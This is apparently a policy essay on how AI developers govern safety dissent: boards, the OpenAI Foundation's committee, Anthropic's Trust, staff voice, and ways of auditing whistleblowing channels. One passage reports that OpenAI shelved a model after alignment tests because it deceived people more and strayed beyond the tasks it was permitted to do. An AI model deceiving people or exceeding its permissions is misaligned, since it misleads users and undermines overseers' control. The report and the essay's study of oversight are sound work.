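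The letter is weak evidence of whether Altman had misled the board, because hardly any of the signatories had seen the board's evidence. They had other reasons to sign. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so signing carried little risk of unemployment. In Granovetter's threshold model, people who didn't want to act alone would also have signed once enough others had. Many employees may have admired Altman, or thought the directors were destroying the company for no stated reason.

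The directors were partly at fault for not explaining their decision, but explaining it would have been hard. Citing evidence from a few senior colleagues would have identified them to an executive who might return, as Altman did. An outside investigator could have interviewed many people, making any one claim harder to trace, and let Altman respond. The directors could then have given staff a summary from someone with no stake in the dispute. But an investigation would have taken weeks, and Toner said the directors had feared Altman would try to undermine them as soon as he suspected anything.

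The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter argue that directors who protect a mission can end up harming it. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their main comparison, Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed while the directors and many researchers who worried most about safety left.

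The danger they describe is real, but their argument rests on very few cases. They also don't show what would have happened if OpenAI's directors had done nothing. Altman would still have been in charge, and the researchers might have left anyway. The crisis also led to some improvements. After its review, WilmerHale recommended an anonymous hotline, which OpenAI then opened.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

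OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was a member at first but left in September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change, on several conditions:

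- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests, under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).
- The committee belongs to the Foundation and can stop the release of a product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who don't sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
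- The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its governance rights. They also reserved the right to go to court in a dispute, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.
- Foundation directors must talk to the attorneys general's offices twice a year, and senior people at the company every quarter, as *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* also notes.

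The rule about the mission is unusually strict. If OpenAI's directors received the researcher's transcripts, they couldn't lawfully reject a delay because it would cost shareholders too much. They could still decide that the danger was small, or that a quick release served the mission. The committee can also require extra safeguards instead of stopping a launch.

Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that its control was "illusory", because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Gioino reported that nearly every Foundation director also sat on the company's board in June 2026. Someone who helped to set a launch date as a company director may therefore have to review it as a Foundation director. The requirement for two separate directors only partly solves this problem.

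A staff concern normally reaches the committee only if the Compliance team or a senior leader passes it on. Delaware's conditions also give the nonprofit access to the company's employees, but this appears alongside operational support, so the access may be mainly for the Foundation's charitable work. Researchers have no stated right to contact committee members, though a member could presumably contact them. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say they had coordinated with board members, so informal contact evidently happens, but it didn't save their jobs.

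### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to people with no financial stake in the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors. By the time Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, it could elect four of seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

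The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can elect directors who might. In the invented case, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to delay the launch, or replace some of them before the nine days ran out.

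Empty seats can weaken the Trust considerably. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) noted in early October that one of the Trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive normally breaks ties, so the Trust's directors could have lost a vote on an ordinary question such as a launch date, even though the Trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board. The tie-break doesn't apply when the chief executive has a conflict of interest, so it wouldn't have protected Dario Amodei in a vote on his own dismissal.

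The trustees have a broad right to request information from the company, though it can withhold some information, such as confidential customer data. But they have to know what to ask for, and Anthropic's published reporting rules don't list them as recipients of staff concerns. A trustee could ask to see every report staff have filed. Without such a request, the Trust may depend on directors or executives to tell it what worries staff.

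Another weakness is a lack of expertise in AI safety. In October 2026 the four serving trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) reports that the board's safety and risk committee consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The trustees and committee members have plenty of experience with large organisations and dangerous technologies, but none of them is known for work on AI safety. If Anthropic's launch team told them that the twenty transcripts were harmless, they would need independent advice to judge whether that was true.

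### What Anthropic's stock listing changed

The listing did not change the Trust's four seats but gave the founders more power over the other three. Anthropic's seven co-founders now jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director the Trust doesn't choose. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares had elected one director. The founders' share disappears if their group has fewer than three members for 90 days.

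Anthropic's directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's directors, they don't have to set shareholders' financial interests aside on safety questions. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, has said that what happened at OpenAI in 2023 could never happen at Anthropic, partly because the directors whom the Trust elects also have duties to shareholders. This may reassure investors, but it may not reassure people who hope the Trust would dismiss a reckless chief executive.

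The listing may also help employees who own shares. Delaware lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue over whether its directors balanced these interests, but they normally need to hold 2 percent of the company. Once the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. At the offer price, 2 percent of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion, an impossible requirement for employees, but many long-serving employees probably hold $2 million worth. They would still struggle to win, because courts defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest.

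Morley and colleagues wrote that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which they called a "failsafe". Fried thinks this makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. The shareholders' power also means that the Trust may be weakest when a safety decision would cost investors the most.

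### Founders with a majority of the votes

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have boards with the usual legal powers, but their founders can replace the directors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds about 60 percent of the company's votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half at Alphabet. Elon Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which owns xAI. The directors of these companies could dismiss a chief executive only if the founders allowed it.

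DeepMind spent years negotiating with its parent company, Google, for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

Outside shareholders have little leverage in such companies. For years Meta resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Lawsuits over directors' duties can still bring some change. In 2025 Alphabet settled one about its compliance with competition law by agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and create a separate board committee for it.

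| Body | Who chooses its members | How a staff concern gets there | Its main power | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Through Compliance or a senior leader | Stopping a release | Executives, if they control what it hears |
| Anthropic's board | The Trust (four seats) and mainly the founders (three) | A report to a director, or the quarterly update | Dismissing the chief executive | The Trust, by replacing its four directors |
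| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The serving trustees | No published route | Electing and removing four directors | A large majority of voters |
| The boards of Meta and Alphabet | In effect, the founders | Mostly through private internal rules | Dismissing the chief executive, on paper | The founders, by replacing directors |

### The model that OpenAI shelved

People below board level can also have authority over a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying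 within the tasks it had permission to do.

OpenAI expected the tests, had set a standard in advance, and treated a failure as a reason not to release, so Jain's team didn't need to organise a petition. At Morton Thiokol, by contrast, the engineers had to prove that *Challenger* would fail. Jain's team had formal authority similar to that of NASA's technical authority, which can refuse to waive a safety requirement. Such authority also makes objecting less personal, because a safety chief who reports a failed test is doing their job.

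OpenAI's safety framework lets its Safety Advisory Group make recommendations but leaves decisions to the company's leaders, so they accepted the result when they shelved the model but were not required to. It isn't publicly known whether any executive wanted to release the model anyway, or whether the board's committee took part. A release was also unusually risky because the model came two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, while California was investigating the company. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

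Tests can only enforce standards that somebody has already written. The three researchers who objected to designs that might make models' reasoning harder to read had no such standard to point to, so they had to persuade people. A developer needs formal authority for the dangers its tests cover and dissent for those they don't cover yet. A good way to use dissent would be to turn a well-founded objection into a test that the next model has to pass.

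### Giving staff a vote

Staff could also have formal power over the board. Anthropic has taken a small step towards this by creating a class of shares for employees other than its founders. The shares give no financial return, and holders can vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that employees get votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

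On this reading, the founders need their employees' votes to overrule the Trust, which gives staff a real check on them. But staff can't use these votes to choose a director. And executives and their employees could together defeat the Trust, as the same kind of coalition defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

Germany has gone much further by requiring many companies to reserve seats for employees on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studies the effects using a change in the law. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats. The reform exempted those with fewer than 500 employees if they incorporated after that date, but older ones remained bound by the rule. Companies incorporated shortly before and shortly after the change were otherwise much alike, so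 differences between them probably come from the employee seats. To check whether company age explained the differences, the researchers also compared limited liability companies from the same years, which the reform hadn't affected.

The study found that companies with employee seats on their boards invested more in things such as buildings and machinery, although economists had often predicted that employees with more power would demand higher pay and that owners would then invest less. These companies also outsourced less work and employed somewhat more skilled staff. They didn't pay higher wages for comparable workers, and there was no clear effect on profits.

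This is fairly good evidence that an AI developer could have a minority of employee directors without damaging its business. It is much weaker evidence that they would make it safer, because the study measured investment and pay, not product safety. With a third of the seats, employees could speak and see documents, but they couldn't win a vote alone. The companies were mostly small, and German employees have unions and elected works councils to support their representatives.

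A related study, *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021), found even smaller effects. It examined a Finnish law that gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation in management bodies. Productivity rose slightly, but employees were no less likely to quit, contrary to what Hirschman's theory would predict. The researchers thought the benefits probably came from better information sharing.

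An employee director could help an AI developer in the same way. The researcher with the twenty transcripts would know a board member who understood them and could ask for the launch team's reasons. Directors have to keep information confidential, so this would also avoid leaks. The other directors would hear about the objection from a colleague with a vote as well as from the executives.

The OpenAI crisis is a reason to be cautious about how many board seats employees should have. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman. If the board had had three more directors, elected by employees, and they had opposed the dismissal as their colleagues later did, the four would have been a minority and Altman would have stayed. The three might instead have supported the dismissal after reading Sutskever's memo, which most of the letter's signatories never saw. Or they might have warned the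 others how staff would react, and the board could then have investigated first and explained itself properly. But they would have owned shares whose sale depended on the outcome. A single employee director on a safety committee, with full access to its documents and no shares at stake in the launch, would supply much of the same information without giving staff the power to protect a chief executive they like.

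## How channels, boards and staff voice could be evaluated

A developer can write a good reporting policy and appoint independent directors without changing any of its launches, so evidence that these arrangements exist does not show whether they work. The Future of Life Institute and AIWI both publish scorecards of developers' reporting systems, but these mainly grade documents and disclosure.

### The AI Safety Index

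In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, which was still its latest in early December. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, three of them about whistleblowing:

- Policy transparency records how much outsiders can read, from nothing at all to a full policy with figures on outcomes.
- Policy quality scores 29 items from 0 to 10. Most come from international standards and the EU's Whistleblower Directive.
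- Reporting culture and track record covers known disputes, non-disparagement agreements, leaders' statements and departures over safety.

The 29 quality items fall into five groups.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and access | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
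| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Google DeepMind has no full public policy but scored higher than OpenAI because the Institute also gave credit for companies' survey answers, which it can't verify and has to assume are true. xAI didn't return the 2026 survey, so its score is based on answers from the previous edition.

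Meta's overall score more than doubled from 2.2 in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, and its score for AI safety provisions rose from 0 to 8. Yet Meta said in its survey answers that its procedure for reporting breaches of its safety framework was still under development. Individual scores can also be unreliable. OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0 between the two editions, although its January 2026 policy describes a line that lets staff exchange messages with Compliance anonymously.

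All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their systems work, for having an outsider certify them, and for monitoring retaliation for a year after an investigation. The Institute also gives a zero when it has no information, so some companies may do these things privately.

The indicator on reporting culture comes closest to measuring practice. Its standard for a good company includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. But the evidence it lists for each company is mostly lawsuits, dismissals and public statements, so a company whose staff are too frightened to speak could have a clean record. The Future of Life Institute recognises that a company can look better in its documents than it is in practice, and says that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines the company's reasonable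 policy scores.

### AIWI's levels of transparency

AIWI sorts companies into three levels. At Level 0, a company says it has a policy and perhaps gives a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including whom it protects and how investigations work. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how much staff trust the system.

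AIWI's table lists only OpenAI at Level 1 and doesn't yet reflect the narrower policy Anthropic published in December 2025. No company has reached Level 2.

AIWI says it rates transparency, not quality, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation. Those figures would still be more useful to a nervous researcher than a well-written policy with no published results.

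### Why the number of reports misleads

The number of reports a channel receives is the number of concerns staff have multiplied by the share they report. Suppose staff at one developer have 50 serious concerns in a year and report 80 percent of them, while staff at another have 400 and report 5 percent. The first developer receives 40 reports and the second 20, so the second looks twice as safe even though its staff have eight times as many concerns.

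Some staff may not know that the channel exists. *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Nowers and Terracol, 2025), a guide for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, says that people stay silent mainly because they believe reporting is futile. A company that fixes either problem should expect more reports at first.

### Following a report to its end

ISO 37002 is the international guideline for running a whistleblowing system. A public draft, ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2020), bases the system on trust, impartiality and protection, and divides the work into receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding cases. It defines wrongdoing as acts or omissions that can cause harm, which is broad enough to include a launch that is legal but dangerous. The final version, ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), has a chapter on evaluating performance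 through indicators, internal audits and management reviews.

Transparency International's principles appear in Terracol's *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2022). The group has since turned them into a 130-question self-assessment (Transparency International, *A framework for optimal whistleblower protection*). Nowers and Terracol add four kinds of indicators: reports of wrongdoing, complaints of retaliation, staff awareness and trust, and the resources behind the system. They recommend reviewing these at least once a year and sharing the findings with staff and the public.

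These guides are for organisations of every kind. Five measures would suit an AI developer.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Share of randomly chosen staff who can say where to send a concern about their own manager | People may know the channel but not trust it |
| Time to reply | Days until a reasoned answer, and the share of answers that arrive before the decision takes effect | An automatic receipt may count as a reply |
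| Share substantiated | Closed reports that reviewers confirmed at least partly | A sensible forecast may be impossible to confirm |
| Share that changed a decision | Closed reports that led to a new test, a safeguard, a delay or another recorded change | Trivial changes may count |
| Reporters' careers | Pay, promotions and departures a year later, compared with similar colleagues | The numbers are small, and anonymous reporters are missing |

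An average reply time can hide the delays that matter most. If five reports about a launch nine days away get answers after 2, 3, 4, 30 and 60 days, the median is four days, but two of the answers come after the launch.

There is no ideal share of substantiated reports. A share near zero suggests that reviewers dismiss too much or that staff misunderstand the channel's purpose, while a share near 100 percent suggests that only people with proof dare to use it. When a report predicts harm, reviewers could instead record whether the concern justified more tests, which they can judge without waiting to see whether the harm occurs.

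Career data should include performance ratings and assignments as well as dismissals. One insider told AIWI that they expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than open retaliation. A single company may have too few cases to tell retaliation from chance. If 30 people filed reports and 10 percent of similar staff leave each year, about three should leave anyway, and six or more would leave by chance about 7 percent of the time. If an outside body pooled 150 reporters from several companies, it would expect 15 departures at the same rate, and twice that number would be very hard to explain by chance.

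### Finding concerns that nobody reported

None of these measures covers people who stayed silent. A company could ask staff directly whether they have kept a concern to themselves, but people who fear the channel may fear the survey too. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, gives them some protection by adding randomness to their answers.

Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees asks 1,000 of them, chosen at random, whether in the past year they had a serious safety concern that they didn't raise with anyone able to act on it. Each person first uses a randomizing device that only they can see, such as a spinner. A quarter of the time, they are instructed to answer yes whatever the truth is. Otherwise, they are instructed to answer honestly.

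If 40 percent answer yes and x is the true share with an unreported concern, then

0.40 = 0.25 + 0.75x

so x is 0.20, or 20 percent. Of the 400 people who said yes, the device told about 250 to do so. The other 150 were among the 750 who answered honestly, and 150 is 20 percent of 750. Nobody can tell which yes came from the device, and only half of the people who said yes actually had a concern.

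This protection makes the estimate less precise. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) / 0.75 ≈ 0.04

or about 4 percentage points. If everyone had answered a direct question honestly, it would have been about 2.5 points. Matching that precision with randomised response would take about 2.7 times as many people.

The estimate implies that roughly 800 to 1,200 employees across the company kept a serious concern to themselves. If the official channel received ten reports that year, at least 80 people stayed silent for every report. An executive who saw only those ten reports would greatly underestimate how many employees had serious concerns.

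The survey measures how many employees are worried, not how many separate problems there are, so the thousand or so employees might all be worried about the same three problems. Someone would still have to find out what the problems were, perhaps through confidential interviews. The survey should also cover what people did, because the students in Amsterdam were far more likely to predict that they would report than to report.

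### A related method in a garment factory

Randomised response fails if people disobey the device. Someone with no concern may refuse to say yes when told to, for fear of looking like a critic. If a fifth of the people told to say yes said no instead, a true share of 20 percent would appear as about 13 percent. Each remaining yes would also be more likely to reflect a real concern, so even more people would avoid saying yes in the next survey.

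Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a version that people can't disobey. They phoned 2,245 workers from two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For a randomly chosen group of workers, the survey system recorded every yes accurately but changed one in five noes to a yes. The interviewers explained this beforehand, so a worker whose yes leaked could say the system had produced it.

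| | Estimated share reported inside the company | Share who said yes to a direct question | Estimated share with automatic yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.0% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.9% | 1.8% | 7.7% |

The first column covers a larger group of workers than the second, so its figure for sexual harassment can be slightly higher. If the last column is right, the factory's own channels received reports of roughly a quarter of the threats and sexual harassment and a sixth of the physical harassment. Boudreau and colleagues also tried to reassure workers by making friendly conversation before the questions and by not asking for the supervisor's name, but these had weaker effects.

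The method makes it hard to act on a single answer. If one in five noes were changed to yes, only about 29 percent of the recorded yeses about sexual harassment would be real. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) therefore suggests mild responses, such as sending a supervisor to a training seminar, and says that dismissal would need further investigation. At an AI developer, a cluster of yeses in one team could justify reading that team's test logs but not punishing its manager.

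In the factory, only 8 percent of teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment had a second victim, so a rule that required two complaints before an investigation would have missed most cases. This problem may be less severe for AI safety, since several people can usually examine the same model, but it would still affect a test that only one person ran.

AI staff may understand the statistics better than most workers, but they will also know that software can store their original answers. An outside organisation should therefore run the survey and hold the data, as a Bangladeshi university institute did for the factory. The results also may not transfer well because the garment workers described things that had happened to them, and Boudreau and colleagues assumed that nobody made a false accusation. Safety concerns are judgements, and some of those found by a survey of AI staff would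 be mistaken.

### Planted reports and outside audits

An auditor could also test a channel by sending it invented reports. One or two directors would know the reports were invented, but the people who handle them would not. A report could describe a skipped test and include realistic transcripts. The auditor would then record how long the reply took, whether the reviewers asked sensible questions, who eventually heard about the report, and whether anyone tried to identify the sender.

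Some planted reports should have an innocent explanation that a careful reviewer could find. Otherwise, a team that agreed with every complaint would get full marks. The reports shouldn't accuse real people, and the auditor should reveal the test before anyone delays a real launch over it. Staff should know that these tests happen a few times a year, and the rules should forbid reviewers from treating a report as a test.

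Failures in these tests are stronger evidence than successes. A channel that loses one report in five will still pass a test of five planted reports about a third of the time, and a test of ten about 11 percent of the time. But a channel that loses even one well-documented report has a fault that somebody should trace.

Planted reports test how a company handles a concern, but they don't measure the fear that keeps people from raising one or reproduce the pressure of a real dispute with a powerful executive. An outside audit of closed cases can come closer to showing how the company handles that pressure. Two auditors would each read a random sample of real case files, with the company's conclusions removed, and decide what they would have done. If the company passed 3 of 40 concerns to senior leaders and the auditors would have passed on 12, the company should explain the difference.

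Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, so part of what these evaluations need may soon exist. METR's staff already have extensive access at Anthropic, but METR would need explicit permission to read confidential reports, and the people who filed them might object. A company is less likely to rehire an auditor who embarrasses it, so the independent directors or a regulator should choose the auditor.

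### Testing a board

A good channel is of little use if its warnings are softened before they reach directors. To check, an auditor could pick 20 serious findings from the developer's raw test records and look for them in the papers that went to the board, noting how long each took to arrive and whether the summary kept the main warning. If 14 reached the directors, but five of those had lost a sentence saying that the safeguards had failed, the board would have received only nine of the 20 warnings intact.

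The auditor should start from the raw records, because board papers can't reveal what managers left out of them.

A second test is whether the board has ever overruled management. A board that has never done so may be weak, but managers may also drop bad plans before directors see them. Earlier drafts of plans can help separate these explanations. If managers often added tests or moved a date after directors asked questions, the board had influence without a formal vote. If plans never changed after the board reviewed them, the directors probably added little.

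An auditor should also check whether the board's decisions lasted, since the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman did not last. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives, so outsiders don't know whose decisions to examine there.

Boards that face few real disputes could rehearse one. Directors would receive a fictional warning nine days before a fictional launch. The auditor would time how long they took to reach the person who ran the tests, get independent advice and find out who had the power to order a delay. A rehearsal can reveal that none of the directors knows whom to call, but it can't show how brave they would be with billions of dollars at stake.

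### Testing staff voice

Much dissent never enters a formal channel, because staff object in meetings, messages and petitions. Before each release, a developer could keep a log where any staff member can enter a serious objection. The main measure would be the share of objections that someone with the power to change the plan answered in writing before the release.

One possible measure is the share of staff objections that managers answer before a release. If staff log twelve objections and managers answer eight before the release, three afterwards and one never, the score is 67 percent. Managers don't have to agree with an objection to answer it. But if a researcher submits twenty worrying transcripts, "the launch team has considered this" shouldn't count as an answer. Managers could usefully reply, for example, that a filter blocks all twenty requests, and attach the results. Outside readers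 could judge whether each reply deals with the main fact in the objection, without seeing who wrote the reply.

Petitions about general policy need a longer test. The company should state which demands it accepts and which it rejects, and someone should check after one year and again after five whether it kept its word. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons would have passed a check after five years but failed one after seven.

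A developer could also run an experiment by introducing the log in a randomly chosen half of its product teams, and in the other half six months later. If the garbled survey then found fewer unreported concerns in the first half, the log would be a more likely cause than good management, because random assignment would have spread the good managers across both groups.

### Comparing objections with later incidents

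Evaluators can also use a log to check how often the objectors were right. In a hypothetical example, a developer makes 200 release decisions over several years.

| | Decisions | Later incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody objected | 170 | 9 | 5% |
| Staff objected and managers went ahead | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Staff objected and managers changed the plan | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Incidents were about six times as common when managers overruled an objection as when nobody had objected. Objections at this company are therefore informative, and managers are probably overruling too many of them. Staff also failed to foresee nine of the 15 incidents.

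The last row is harder to interpret because the ten changes may have prevented incidents, or the objectors may have been wrong. If the company counted all 30 objections together, the incident rate would fall to 20 percent, and staff would look less perceptive because managers had acted on some of their objections.

Forecasts are easier to judge if staff attach a probability. If they give a one-in-four chance of an incident in each of 20 cases, and managers go ahead every time, about five incidents should follow. If six follow, the forecasts were reasonable, even though most of the warnings didn't come true. This method works for frequent, moderate failures. It is almost no use for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a company shouldn't wait for one to get the data.

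### Who could run the tests

Nowers and Terracol intend their indicators for staff representatives and regulators as well as companies. That is sensible, because a company that designs, runs and publishes its own test can stop at any stage if the results look bad. The costs below are rough estimates for a developer with 5,000 employees. The standards for failure are judgements, and the testers should settle them before they see any results.

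| Test | Who could run it | Rough cost | How a company could game it | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled staff survey | A university or survey organisation | 170 hours of staff time, plus fees | Define "serious concern" very narrowly | Ten or more silent people for every report |
| Reporters' careers | A regulator or auditor with records from several companies | A few weeks a year | Give reporters worse work on the same pay | Worse outcomes than chance can easily explain |
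| Ten planted reports | An outside auditor, with one or two directors informed | About 50 working days | Warn the reviewers | A lost report, or an attempt to identify the sender |
| Audit of 40 closed cases | Two auditors whom a regulator or independent directors choose | About 80 working days | Leave awkward files out of the sample | Auditors would have escalated many more cases |
| Board papers against raw findings | An auditor working for independent directors | Two or three weeks | Keep bad news out of written records | A serious finding that never reached directors |
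| Log of objections | Staff representatives and the board's safety committee | A few hours per objection | Discourage entries, or send stock replies | A release with a serious objection unanswered |
| Objections against incidents | Researchers with access to both lists | A few weeks a year | Leave incidents off the list | Far more incidents after overruled objections than after unopposed launches |

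Running several tests together makes them harder to game. A manager who discouraged people from using the log would improve the log's score, but the survey would then show more unreported concerns. The incident list also needs an outside check, because a company may not disclose every incident, as OpenAI's admissions to Californian investigators showed.

Staff could run a version of the survey without their employer's permission, perhaps through the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Worried employees are more likely to take part, so the percentage with unreported concerns would probably be too high, but the number would still be informative. If 200 verified employees at one developer took part and the method implied that about 100 had unreported concerns, a board that had seen ten reports would have good reason to commission a proper survey.
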